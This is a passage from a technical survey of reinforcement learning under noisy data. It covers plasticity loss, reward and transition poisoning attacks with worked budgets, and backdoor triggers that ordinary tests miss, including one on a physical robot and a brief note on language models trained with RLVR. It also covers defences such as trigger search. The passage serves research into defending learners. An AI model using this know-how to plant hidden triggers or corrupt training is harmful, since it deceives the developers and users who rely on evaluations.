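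| Algorithm and tasks | Score without resets (95% interval) | Score with resets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, robots with direct readings of their state | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, robots with camera images | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |

Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, using each method's best settings. The intervals for SAC overlap, but the gains are similar in all three cases, between 26% and 34%.

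Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily, more than doubling SAC's score at 32 updates per step. They also helped more when the targets were noisier. A target combines one or more real rewards with the agent's own estimate of the rewards that follow, and using more real rewards makes it less biased but more variable. On Atari, resets brought no improvement with 3 real rewards per target and up to 40% with 20.

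In some failed runs, the critic's estimates grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. This can happen because a network uses the same weights for similar states. Suppose raising the estimate for one state by 1 also raises the estimate for the next state by 1.05. With γ = 0.99, the first state's target then rises by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, so the critic raises its estimate again, and the target moves further away. After 100 rounds, an error would be about 48 times its original size.

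Hussing and colleagues (2024), cited by Bordne and Biedenkapp, attribute the damage done by early training to such divergence rather than to overfitting. An early replay buffer covers few actions, so it has no data to correct an overestimate for an action the agent has never tried. Nikishin and colleagues' experiments fit either explanation, since replacing weights with new random ones removes inflated estimates as well as overfitted ones.

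### A simulated ant on changing ground

Dohare and colleagues studied an agent trained with PPO, which learns only from recent data and soon discards it, so early records cannot dominate the buffer. The agent controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant-like robot and earned rewards mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the agent had to adapt the ant's way of walking.

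Across 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change of friction and then got worse and worse. To check whether the changing friction alone explained the decline, Dohare and colleagues also ran the task 30 times with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

The second experiment shows that an agent's own learning can cause enough of a shift to make it lose its ability to learn, even when its surroundings stay the same. Researchers usually train on this task for only about 3 million steps, so they would stop just before the decline. During the collapse, most of the network's units became inactive, the feature rank fell and the weights grew. Dohare and colleagues attribute the decline to both forgetting and plasticity loss, because the ant first lost a good way of walking and then could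 not relearn it.

Part of the problem came from the optimizer, Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, a new gradient contributes 10% to the first average, but its square contributes only 0.1% to the second. If a large gradient G follows a long series of tiny ones, the step is about 0.1G / √(0.001G²) = 3.2 times the learning rate. If new gradients contribute 1% to both averages, the step is about 0.01G / √(0.01G²) = 0.1 times the learning rate. Using 1% for both averages made PPO much better on the changing ground, but its performance still declined after the first two changes in friction.

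Full resets don't help PPO, because it has no long record to relearn from and would return to its starting point. Dohare and colleagues instead replaced a few units at a time, a method they call continual backpropagation. It scores each unit by multiplying the average size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. The unit then can't be replaced again for 10,000 updates. In the ant's network, which had 256 units in each hidden layer, the method replaced at most one unit per layer about every 39 updates.

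This, together with a small penalty on large weights, kept the ant improving throughout the 50 million steps with constant friction. The penalty alone also prevented the collapse, but only when it was strong enough to keep the weights very small, which left the ant with a mediocre gait.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to restore plasticity without the sudden loss of performance that a full reset causes. Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raise and then lower the learning rate, and in some experiments they also keep the weights at their original size. On Atari games, agents recovered faster from a rise in the learning rate than from a reset.

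The benefit of repeatedly raising the learning rate depended on how much the agents reused their data. When they made one update for every four steps, repeated rises did about as well as lowering the rate once. With more updates per step, scores improved in several games, but learning became unstable in others, including *Seaquest*. Lyle and colleagues got better results by ending the rises after ten cycles and keeping the rate low afterward, which suggests that these agents needed high plasticity mainly early in training.

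Wu and colleagues change the data and leave the network alone. Their method samples recent records more often, with

weight of a record = the larger of (1 − age / T) and a fixed minimum

where T sets how fast the weight falls. If T is a million steps, a record that is 500,000 steps old has half the weight of a new one. This offsets the 1/k decline in the influence of new episodes, and Wu and colleagues report better scores with three algorithms on robot and Atari tasks. It works like a mild form of the short memory in the two-armed example.

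In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to a network's weights that makes it easy to train again. Each layer's weight matrix stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it in others. FIRE sets all these stretch factors to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. If the factors were 5, 1 and 0.01, the layer had almost stopped using the third direction, and after the change it uses all three equally. The new matrix is the closest to the old weights of all those with every factor equal to 1, so the network should keep more of what it has learned than after a random reset.

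The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues report that FIRE beat both ordinary training and standard resets on simulated humanoid robots and Atari games. They applied it only once per run, at the halfway point, so the results don't show whether it can maintain plasticity over a run as long as the ant's 50 million steps.

### Why sensor noise is harder than motor noise

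Random motor errors leave an agent with an ordinary Markov decision process, while sensor errors break the Markov property. If a motor carries out a command to step forward 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, the agent simply faces a world in which the command works with probability 0.9. In general, action noise replaces the transition probabilities P with

P′(s′ | s, a) = sum over all ã of P(s′ | s, ã) × ρ(ã | a)

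where ρ(ã | a) is the probability that the motor carries out ã when the agent commands a.

When a robot's sensor is noisy, earlier readings help the agent estimate the robot's state. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be tipping left or right, and its tilt sensor gives the wrong side 20% of the time. After one reading of "left", the probability that it is really tipping left is 80%. If the previous reading was also "left", the probability rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, assuming that the robot is still tipping the same way and the sensor's errors are independent. An agent that acts only on the latest reading cannot use the earlier one. Noise in the reward, such as from a checker that errs at random, affects only the score and leaves the state visible.

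*Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent with noisy observations in effect follows a blend of its policies for all the states it might confuse. For example, if it has learned to push right when it tips left and left when it tips right, a sensor that reports the wrong direction 20% of the time makes it push the wrong way just as often. The critic then learns the value of this blend, which can differ greatly from the value of the policy the agent would follow with a perfect sensor.

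Sun and colleagues also identify a weakness in how critics learn. For a simple critic that multiplies each sensor reading by a weight, adds up the results and trains on squared error, the sensitivity of the training error to the readings is proportional to

|target − prediction| × size of the weights

If the target is 50 and a misreading raises the prediction to 80, the gap is 30. A worse misreading that raises the prediction to 110 doubles the gap to 60 and so doubles the sensitivity, which has no upper limit.

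Distributional methods avoid this by dividing the possible returns into ranges and predicting a probability for each. Their error then depends on differences between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, these methods suffered less from noisy observations during training. Bordne and Biedenkapp mention that Farebrother and colleagues (2024) found that, on Atari, predicting probabilities for ranges beat using squared error only when the actions were noisy.

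### Learning to walk with noisy sensors

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether preserving plasticity helps agents learn from noisy data. They trained SAC in simulation to make a humanoid walk, a four-legged robot run, and a simpler two-legged walker run. They added independent random errors to either every observation or every action, with a standard deviation of up to 0.05 for observations and 0.3 for actions.

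The experiments compared plain SAC with three variants, one with resets every 200,000 steps, one with layer normalization (which keeps the signals inside the network in a stable range) and one with both. Each agent trained for one million steps. Every setting was run with five random seeds and with one, four and eight updates per step, and the best number of updates was then used for each method.

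Mild observation noise badly hurt plain SAC on the humanoid and the four-legged robot, whereas action noise did noticeable harm only at higher levels. But the two noise scales aren't comparable, because an error in an action passes through the robot's mechanics before it affects the next state. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the hidden state caused the harm. Observation noise may have corrupted the readings that matter most for choosing an action.

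Resets, layer normalization and the two combined all improved final scores on the two harder tasks, the four-legged robot and the humanoid, but not on the two-legged walker. The gains were largest on the four-legged robot. On the humanoid, all four methods scored about the same at an observation noise of 0.05. Averaged over the three tasks, the relative advantage of resets grew with observation noise. Resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow as that noise increased.

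Some of that growth comes from how Bordne and Biedenkapp scale the scores. They divide each method's improvement over a random agent by the improvement of the best method at the same noise level. A 100-point gain from resets therefore counts as 0.125 when the best method is 800 points above random, but as 0.5 when noise cuts that lead to 200 points. They chose this scale because noise leaves less room for improvement, but it means the scaled advantage can grow even when resets don't add more points.

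The plasticity tests gave a different picture for each robot:

- On the four-legged robot, most agents that failed to beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise produced more such agents.
- On the humanoid, the same link was weaker. Many agents failed under high noise after only a mild loss of plasticity, and some failed without any noise.
- On the two-legged walker, observation noise left the networks more plastic on average, and agents with more plasticity scored slightly worse.

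Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise keeps the easy task from becoming too easy, so the network doesn't settle on a simple behaviour early. This explanation is a guess. The link between plasticity and failure on the harder tasks is also a correlation. Noise may cause failure by destroying plasticity, but an agent that fails for another reason also collects poor data, which could damage its network.

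### Whether early noise or unstable values do the damage

Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that plasticity loss stops noise from averaging out, because a network that has overfitted to early records keeps the errors in them. Some of their results fit this idea. In the hardest settings, plasticity fell most at the start of training, and observation noise made the fall steeper. With resets alone, the drop after each reset became smaller until it almost disappeared.

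Other results count against the explanation that agents overfit to early noise. More updates per step should worsen this overfitting, but agents with high update rates were generally not more affected by high noise. The worst failures also had a different symptom. When plain SAC trained the four-legged robot at an observation noise of 0.05, its value estimates grew enormously and training never recovered. On the humanoid, the estimates did not diverge like this, and the methods differed less.

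Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC with noisy data, keeping the value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early records. Noise made divergence more likely, while ordinary plasticity loss mostly caused a gradual decline. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' point that a squared error gives large misreadings unlimited influence, though nobody has shown that this influence caused the divergence in the four-legged robot.

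Resets seem to work because they address both divergence and loss of plasticity. Layer normalization mainly prevented divergence and still allowed some loss of plasticity. Surprisingly, adding it to resets made the results worse at every level of observation noise, and these agents continued to lose plasticity slowly after each reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp have no explanation for why the two methods conflict. Under action noise, the combination did better than resets alone, so the best remedy may depend on whether the noise affects observations or actions.

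### Noise during training and noise at deployment

The most direct evidence that noise harms learning itself still comes from the cart-pole benchmark, where training with noisy observations lowered scores even in noisy tests. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) found that agents coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics, and that algorithms designed for robustness did about as well as ordinary ones.

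Bordne and Biedenkapp say their walking experiments confirm that noise during training harms agents. But the results they give compare agents trained at different noise levels, and a noisy sensor makes walking harder even for an agent that has learned perfectly. Separating this effect from any harm to learning would require training agents with and without noise and testing both groups at every noise level, as in the cart-pole study. The gains from resets are better evidence that noise disrupts learning, because a reset gives the agent no extra information about its state. If noise only obscured the state, resets should not have become relatively more useful as noise increased.

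The question matters for policies that will run on physical robots, because researchers often add noise to a simulator to prepare a policy for real conditions. An agent that learns on a physical robot has to train on noisy readings because it cannot get clean ones.

### What simulation leaves untested

Bordne and Biedenkapp added equally large errors to every reading, from joint angles to speeds, and drew new errors at each step. Real sensors can measure one quantity accurately and another poorly, and their readings can arrive late or be off by the same amount for hours. An error that never changes doesn't average out, however well the network keeps its plasticity. The experiments also didn't include random changes in the robot's mechanics, such as a foot that slips. Glossop and colleagues' results suggest that such changes would do harm at lower levels than the action noise, which Bordne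 and Biedenkapp describe as unrealistically high.

The ant learned on changing ground but with exact sensors, while the robots with noisy sensors learned in a world that stayed the same. A robot outdoors would face both problems, and a method that helps with one could make the other worse. For example, sampling recent records more often should help after the ground changes, but it gives the agent fewer readings to average out the noise.

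Simulators also hide some of the time and risk of damage involved in training a real robot. At 20 actions per second, 50 million steps would take a real robot 29 days of continuous walking, so a collapse that appears only after 3 million steps could take almost two days to show up. Each full reset makes the agent clumsy again for thousands of steps, during which a real robot could fall and break a leg.

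## Attackers who alter what a learner records

The sensor errors in the robot experiments affected every reading, whatever the agent was doing. An attacker can choose which records to alter, and in the two-armed example that choice mattered more than the error rate. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) altered rewards in several ways under the same limits. Altering rewards at random moments had little effect in most of their tests, while altering them according to the agent's action usually left it with a poor policy.

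An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A poor policy produces a low return, but an agent with a backdoor performs normally in every ordinary test, so a developer who watches only the return has no reason to suspect anything.

### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, which signals it can change and by how much, and what it wants to achieve. The main studies of poisoning differ most in what the attacker knows. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker that knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's value estimates at every step. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker that knows the environment but not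 the algorithm. Xu and colleagues' attacker knows neither, sees only the current state, action and reward, and has too little memory to learn from earlier ones.

In all three studies, the attacker can alter rewards, and in the study by Rakhsha and colleagues it can also alter which state follows an action. Zhang and colleagues limit how much the attacker can change any one reward, but not how many rewards it can change. Xu and colleagues limit both, as well as the total change in an episode.

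The attackers also have different goals. Zhang and colleagues' attacker wants the agent to take particular actions in particular states, and Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker wants it to adopt a complete policy of the attacker's choice. Xu and colleagues' attacker only wants the return to be low, which is easier to achieve and helps explain why this attacker needs so little knowledge.

### How altered rewards change the ranking of actions

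Zhang and colleagues study Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the attacker's change to the reward r. The resulting error in the value estimate then spreads, as any such error does, to the estimates for states that lead to s.

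The running example is a row of five states. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move left in the left-most state, where it will bump into a wall. Moving right there is worth 0.385 and moving left is worth 0.247, so the attacker has to overcome a gap of 0.139.

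Small alterations add up over future steps. If the attacker adds an amount Δ to every reward, each value eventually rises by Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ + …, which comes to 10Δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that no pattern of alterations up to Δ can move an estimate further than this in the long run. At best, the attacker raises one action's value by 10Δ and lowers the other's by 10Δ, so it cannot close a gap of 0.139 unless Δ is at least 0.139 / 20 = 0.0069. In general, the learner eventually finds the best policy despite the attack if

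Δ < (1 − γ) × smallest gap / 2

where the smallest gap is the least difference in value between the best and second-best action in any state. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

The protection is weak in practice, because a limit of 0.0069 is 7% of the penalty for a single move. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the gap stayed the same, the safe limit would be a tenth as large, because a far-sighted agent adds up more altered rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest widening the gap by designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the rest. This helps only if the attacker can't respond with larger alterations.

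Zhang and colleagues also give a limit above which an attack can always succeed. It is (1 + γ) / 2 times the gap in the targeted state, or 0.132 in the example. The attack raises the value of the attacker's chosen action by half the gap and lowers the values of the other actions by the same amount. It may need a further change of up to γ times half the gap to cancel the effect on neighbouring states. The theory does not establish whether an attack can succeed at limits between 0.0069 and 0.132. In experiments with a limit of 0.1, every attack they tried still worked.

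### Why an attacker who watches the learner is faster

A fixed attack alters each reward based on the current state, action and next state, using the same rule throughout training. An adaptive attack also uses the agent's current estimates.

A fixed attack depends on the agent reaching the states that matter, which can take a long time. Suppose the agent explores 10% of the time by choosing at random between two actions, so it takes the action it does not favour 5% of the time. If reaching a state requires four such actions in a row, the chance is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of such actions required.

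An adaptive attacker can shorten the wait by steering the agent. It makes the route to the chosen state look attractive, changes the ranking of actions there, and then moves on to the next state, while keeping the changes it has already made. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps during which the agent still disagrees with the attacker's policy is, on average, at most

k|S||A|H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) × (|A| / ε)ᵏ × D

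where k is the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode and ε is the exploration rate. D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, if the agent follows the best route apart from its random exploration.

With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20, so three target states multiply it by 8,000. The attack is therefore fast only if the attacker targets few states. In grid worlds, where the agent moves between neighbouring squares, the bound grows as a polynomial in the number of states, provided that k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number and episodes are not too long.

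The result also requires large alterations. Altering one reward by δ moves an estimate by only α × δ, so overturning a gap of 1 in a single update requires changing the reward by about 1.1 if α is 0.9, and by about 100 if α is 0.01. All of Zhang and colleagues' main experiments used 0.9, which makes the learner unusually easy to sway. A learner with a lower α is still vulnerable, because the limit above which an attack can always succeed does not depend on α, but the attacker would need larger alterations or more time.

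For fixed attacks, Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the time needed, exponential in the number of states. This does not rule out a faster fixed attack, although they write in their summary that fixed attacks require exponential time. Their experiments support that claim for rows of 3 to 12 states, where the time the best fixed attack needed grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row. The time for adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the length.

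In the five-state row, the best adaptive attack took control after 13 steps on average when it could change each reward by up to 1. A fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 took 9,430 steps. The limits differ, but raising the limit helped fixed attacks only a little. When the limit was 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. A cap on the size of rewards can therefore remove much of the advantage of watching the learner, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

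Finding a good adaptive attack is also a learning problem, and it can be hard. Zhang and colleagues trained a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the alterations. When trained from scratch, this second agent did not achieve all the attacker's goals in any of four tests, probably because it rarely saw the first agent reach the less visited states. It succeeded when it started from a strategy the researchers had designed by hand.

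### Altering what an action leads to

An attacker who cannot alter the rewards may still be able to change which state follows an action. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a warehouse's stock, where supply and demand determine the next state. An attacker who places false orders changes that state without directly altering any reward.

Suppose a delivery robot arrives on time on 90% of trips by a short route and 70% by a long one. An attacker who blocks the short route on half of the trips cuts that route's on-time rate to 45%, and the robot learns to prefer the long one. The long route really is better while the attack lasts, and every record in the robot's memory is accurate, so a check on its sensors would find nothing wrong.

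Attacks on transitions are not always possible. If every state gives the same rewards, changing where an action leads cannot change which action looks best. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attack exists if the policy the attacker wants the agent to learn gives high enough immediate rewards or leads to good enough states. Their method leaves that policy's transitions alone and makes the other actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward. By contrast, attacks on rewards are always possible if the attacker can change rewards by any amount.

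They tested reward attacks and transition attacks in a small environment with four states and two actions. The attacker wanted its policy to earn more reward per step than every other policy, by a chosen margin. Reward attacks worked at every margin, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Transition attacks were impossible at margins above 0.85.

Such attacks require less tampering when the learner is efficient. Once it has learned the policy the attacker wants, it rarely tries anything else, so the attacker has little left to alter. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the number of steps on which the learner departs from that policy is at most proportional to its regret in the altered environment, plus a constant. If regret grows with the square root of time, training 100 times longer produces at most about ten times as many departures, so their share of all steps falls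 to about a tenth of what it was. A standard guarantee of low regret therefore limits the tampering an attacker needs as well as the learner's losses, unless the algorithm also allows for corrupted data.

The attacker's effort falls in this way only if the attacker leaves rewards and transitions alone whenever the agent does what the attacker wants. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, attacks without that restriction needed smaller changes to the environment, but the attacker had to keep making them for as long as the agent kept learning.

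*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) later studied an attacker who controls another agent that the learner trains alongside. This attacker changes neither the rewards nor the environment's rules. In one example, the learner earns 1 for matching the other agent's action, which is either a or b. It earns a smaller amount r for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. An attacker who wants the learner to do nothing can make the other agent choose at random, which cuts the average reward for trying to match to 0.5. The attack therefore works only if r is above 0.5.

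Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known method decides this quickly in every case. This doesn't protect any particular system, and their own search methods found workable attacks in several test environments. They also cite a result by Rangi and colleagues that reward attacks can be impossible when rewards must stay within fixed bounds. The claim that reward attacks always work depends on letting the attacker set rewards to any value.

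### Deep networks and attackers who know little

The theory above covers small environments where a table can hold every value. Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker with almost no knowledge could harm deep reinforcement learning. They attacked six algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on eight standard tasks, from balancing a pole to making simulated robots run.

Their simplest attack changed rewards at random moments. If an attacker subtracts 2 from a random 10% of rewards, every action loses 0.2 on average, so the ranking of policies doesn't change when all episodes have the same length. The ranking can change if the agent's behaviour affects episode length, because longer episodes lose more reward in total. In most tests, agents under this attack did about as well as agents that weren't attacked.

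The other two attacks depended on the agent's action. One made arbitrarily chosen actions look bad, so the agent learned to avoid them even where one was the right choice. The other made an arbitrary action look best in every state. The attacker didn't need to know which action was right for either attack. Xu and colleagues let the attacker alter between 0.5% and 20% of training steps, depending on the test. Both attacks usually lowered the return substantially, though which did more harm varied by task. Some agents withstood them. For example, the attacks largely failed against one version of deep Q-learning on a spacecraft-landing task.

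As in Rakhsha and colleagues' analysis, a small budget can be enough because the agent soon avoids the actions that the attacker penalizes, and the attacker alters nothing when the agent does what the attacker wants. If the agent takes a penalized action on only 5% of its steps, the attacker needs to alter at most 5% of the rewards.

Xu and colleagues scored each run by the best policy the agent found at any point in training, so a developer who kept the final policy could end up with a worse one. However, each alteration was larger than the typical range of the average reward per step. Such alterations could stand out in tasks like pole balancing, where every successful step normally gives the same reward.

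Xu and colleagues mention a robust algorithm whose designers had tested it on deep learners by reversing rewards. Reversing rewards was a weak attack in Xu and colleagues' own experiments, so an algorithm that survives it may still fail against a stronger one.

As with a faulty checker, a developer can look for false rewards by comparing a random sample of the recorded rewards with a second, independent measurement. These checks should begin early, because attacks of this kind alter the most rewards before the agent has settled on a policy. The checks would not reveal the blocked delivery route, because every record there is true.

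### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent without making it worse at its task. During training, the attacker adds a signal, the trigger, to a small share of the agent's observations and makes a chosen action look rewarding whenever the trigger is present. The network learns to take that action when the trigger appears, while also learning the real task. Ordinary observations don't contain the trigger, so the two behaviors rarely conflict, and the agent's usual return stays almost the same.

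*TrojDRL* (Kiourti and colleagues, 2019) showed that altering observations and rewards could plant a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning agents. Later attacks needed fewer alterations. *BadRL* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) targeted the states with the most influence on learning. In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), the attacker examined complete episodes before choosing what to change.

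A trigger can also be a sequence of events. In *BackdooRL* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), a series of moves by the opponent in a two-player game triggered losing behaviour that had been trained into the agent. A tester who examines one observation at a time would see nothing unusual. In principle, somebody who can tamper with the training questions or the verifier could also train a language model under RLVR to respond in a chosen way to a phrase that ordinary tests don't contain.

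### A backdoor in a physical robot

Researchers developed most of these attacks in simulations, where the attacker could control everything the agent observed. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to use a camera and a laser scanner to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight ahead into an obstacle.

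An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but can't control the laser readings, so the same patch reaches the policy with different readings each time. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy to respond to a family of similar patches. They compared this attack with earlier ones that used a single pattern. Every attack altered 5% of the training steps. They trained the policies in simulation with PPO or its older relative TRPO, and tested them on the physical robot.

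| Attack | Reached the goal, no trigger (PPO) | Obeyed the trigger (PPO) | Reached the goal, no trigger (TRPO) | Obeyed the trigger (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| *TrojDRL* | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| *BadRL* | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| *SleeperNets* | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

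With PPO, the strongest attack lowered ordinary performance by only two percentage points. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 3,500 test drives with each policy. It would also require a clean policy for comparison, which a company that bought a backdoored policy wouldn't have.

The variety of patches made the largest difference. When Huang and colleagues used a single patch instead, the robot obeyed the trigger 43.4% of the time. When they altered random steps instead of the most influential ones, it obeyed 51.6% of the time. Altering more training steps gave the attacker little extra control and made the attack easier to notice. At 15% of training steps, the robot obeyed the trigger 89.4% of the time, but its success rate without the trigger fell to 81.6%.

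These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do by tampering with data alone. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data, but their procedure also uses a separate update to push the policy directly toward the attacker's action, which only someone who controls the training program could do. The results are better evidence about a dishonest supplier of trained policies than about an outsider who alters records. They also come from one type of robot in an indoor space with stationary obstacles.

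### Finding a trigger by searching for failures

Defences against backdoors differ in what they require. Some examine or retrain the network, which customers cannot do if the supplier only lets them send it observations and receive actions. Others need clean data, meaning observations that the defender knows do not contain the trigger.

*Provable Defense* (Bharti and colleagues, 2022) uses clean observations to identify the patterns that normally occur, then filters everything else out of what the agent sees. It doesn't need the network's weights. A trigger made of ordinary-looking features would be harder to filter out. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang and colleagues, 2019), originally a defence for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the network to ignore it. *BIRD* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes the parts of the network that respond to the backdoor. Both need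 the weights as well as clean data.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger without the agent's weights or clean data. It runs the suspect agent in a simulator and tries sequences of opponent moves or changes to the picture. It scores each sequence by how much reward the agent loses, then tries more variations of the most harmful ones. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from game-playing programs.

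They tested the search on games between simulated robots and on a simulated mobile phone network. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier method that trains a second agent to provoke failures.

| Test | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
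| Ant-like robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search reported no triggers in agents without a backdoor. Its advantage over *PolicyCleanse* is clearest when the backdoor rarely responds, which is also when ordinary testing is least likely to reveal the backdoor. In that setting, the search still missed more than a quarter of the time. Random search scored high on the ant-like robots, which suggests that the planted trigger there was not very hard to find by chance.

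### Stopping a known trigger

After finding a trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* leaves the network unchanged and checks for similar inputs during use. When it finds one, it simulates several actions over a short period and replaces the agent's choice with the one that leads to the highest reward. In the humanoid game, this raised the agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for *PolicyCleanse*.

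An agent with no backdoor won only 47.0% of its games against the same opponent. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the extra planning, which would help any agent, rather than from countering the backdoor. With the ant-like robots, *PolicyCleanse* did better, winning 40.3% of games compared with 31.3% for *Plan2Cleanse*.

Chen and colleagues also compared defences on the Atari games Pong and Breakout, where the trigger was a small patch in the picture. Higher scores are better.

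| Defence | Needs weights | Needs clean data | Pong, trigger present | Breakout, trigger present | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.03 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| *Neural Cleanse* | Yes | Yes | −0.04 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| *BIRD* | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| *Provable Defense* | No | Yes | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | No | No | 0.95 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

*Neural Cleanse* harmed the agent more than the backdoor did, so defences borrowed from image classification should be tested on agents before they are used. *BIRD* and *Provable Defense* restored most of the lost score but slightly worsened the agent's performance when no trigger was present. *Plan2Cleanse* avoided this loss because it intervenes only when it detects a trigger.

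Replanning took about 2,000 simulated steps for each replaced action in the robot games. In the phone network, 50 steps were enough, and the delay averaged 26 milliseconds, fast enough for that use. A company would also need a simulator accurate enough to predict the results of the next few actions. Chen and colleagues argue that a short planning period tolerates moderate simulator errors, but they did not test the method on a physical robot.

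Published results for other defences may not hold in new settings. Chen and colleagues wanted to include *SHINE* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, but left it out because they couldn't reach its reported performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

Checking the training data is not enough either. Chen and colleagues cite Vyas and colleagues (2025), who planted a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network, without altering any data. A search for failures could still find such a backdoor, because it examines only the agent's behavior.

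But the search finds only triggers that cause a failure it can measure. If the patch on the floor made a TurtleBot3 detour past a particular door but still reach its goal, the reward would hardly change. Chen and colleagues let the defender define other outcomes as failures, but the defender would have to anticipate that detour.

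## Learning algorithms with a guarantee against corrupted episodes

A search for triggers starts only after an attack has shaped the policy. Theorists have also designed learners that limit the harm during training, and have proved that the limits hold for every attack within a stated budget. The best of these learners lose reward roughly in proportion to that budget, and no learner can do fundamentally better. The proofs apply mainly to small tasks, and they give no useful guarantee when the false data never stop.

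### Regret and the corruption budget

Regret measures what an agent loses while it learns. Over T episodes it is

regret = sum over episodes of (V* − V^π)

where V* is the expected return of the best policy and V^π that of the policy the agent used in that episode. Both values refer to the uncorrupted environment, so a false reward counts only through the bad choices it causes. In the two-armed example, where arm A pays 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5, an agent that pulls B for a million rounds has a regret of 200,000. Without corruption, good algorithms have a regret that grows with √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

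The corruption budget C limits how much the adversary can interfere. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines C as the number of episodes in which the adversary replaces the rewards, the transitions or both. Later work adds up the sizes of the changes instead. If the adversary shifts the reward by 0.001 in each of a million one-step episodes, C is a million by the first definition and 1,000 by the second.

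Some such limit is necessary when the adversary can alter transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) cites results that any learner's regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode if the adversary chooses transitions freely in every episode. An adversary that changes only rewards is much easier to handle. Even if it sets every reward, some algorithms have regret that still grows with √T, measured against the best fixed policy for those rewards.

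### Why optimistic exploration fails

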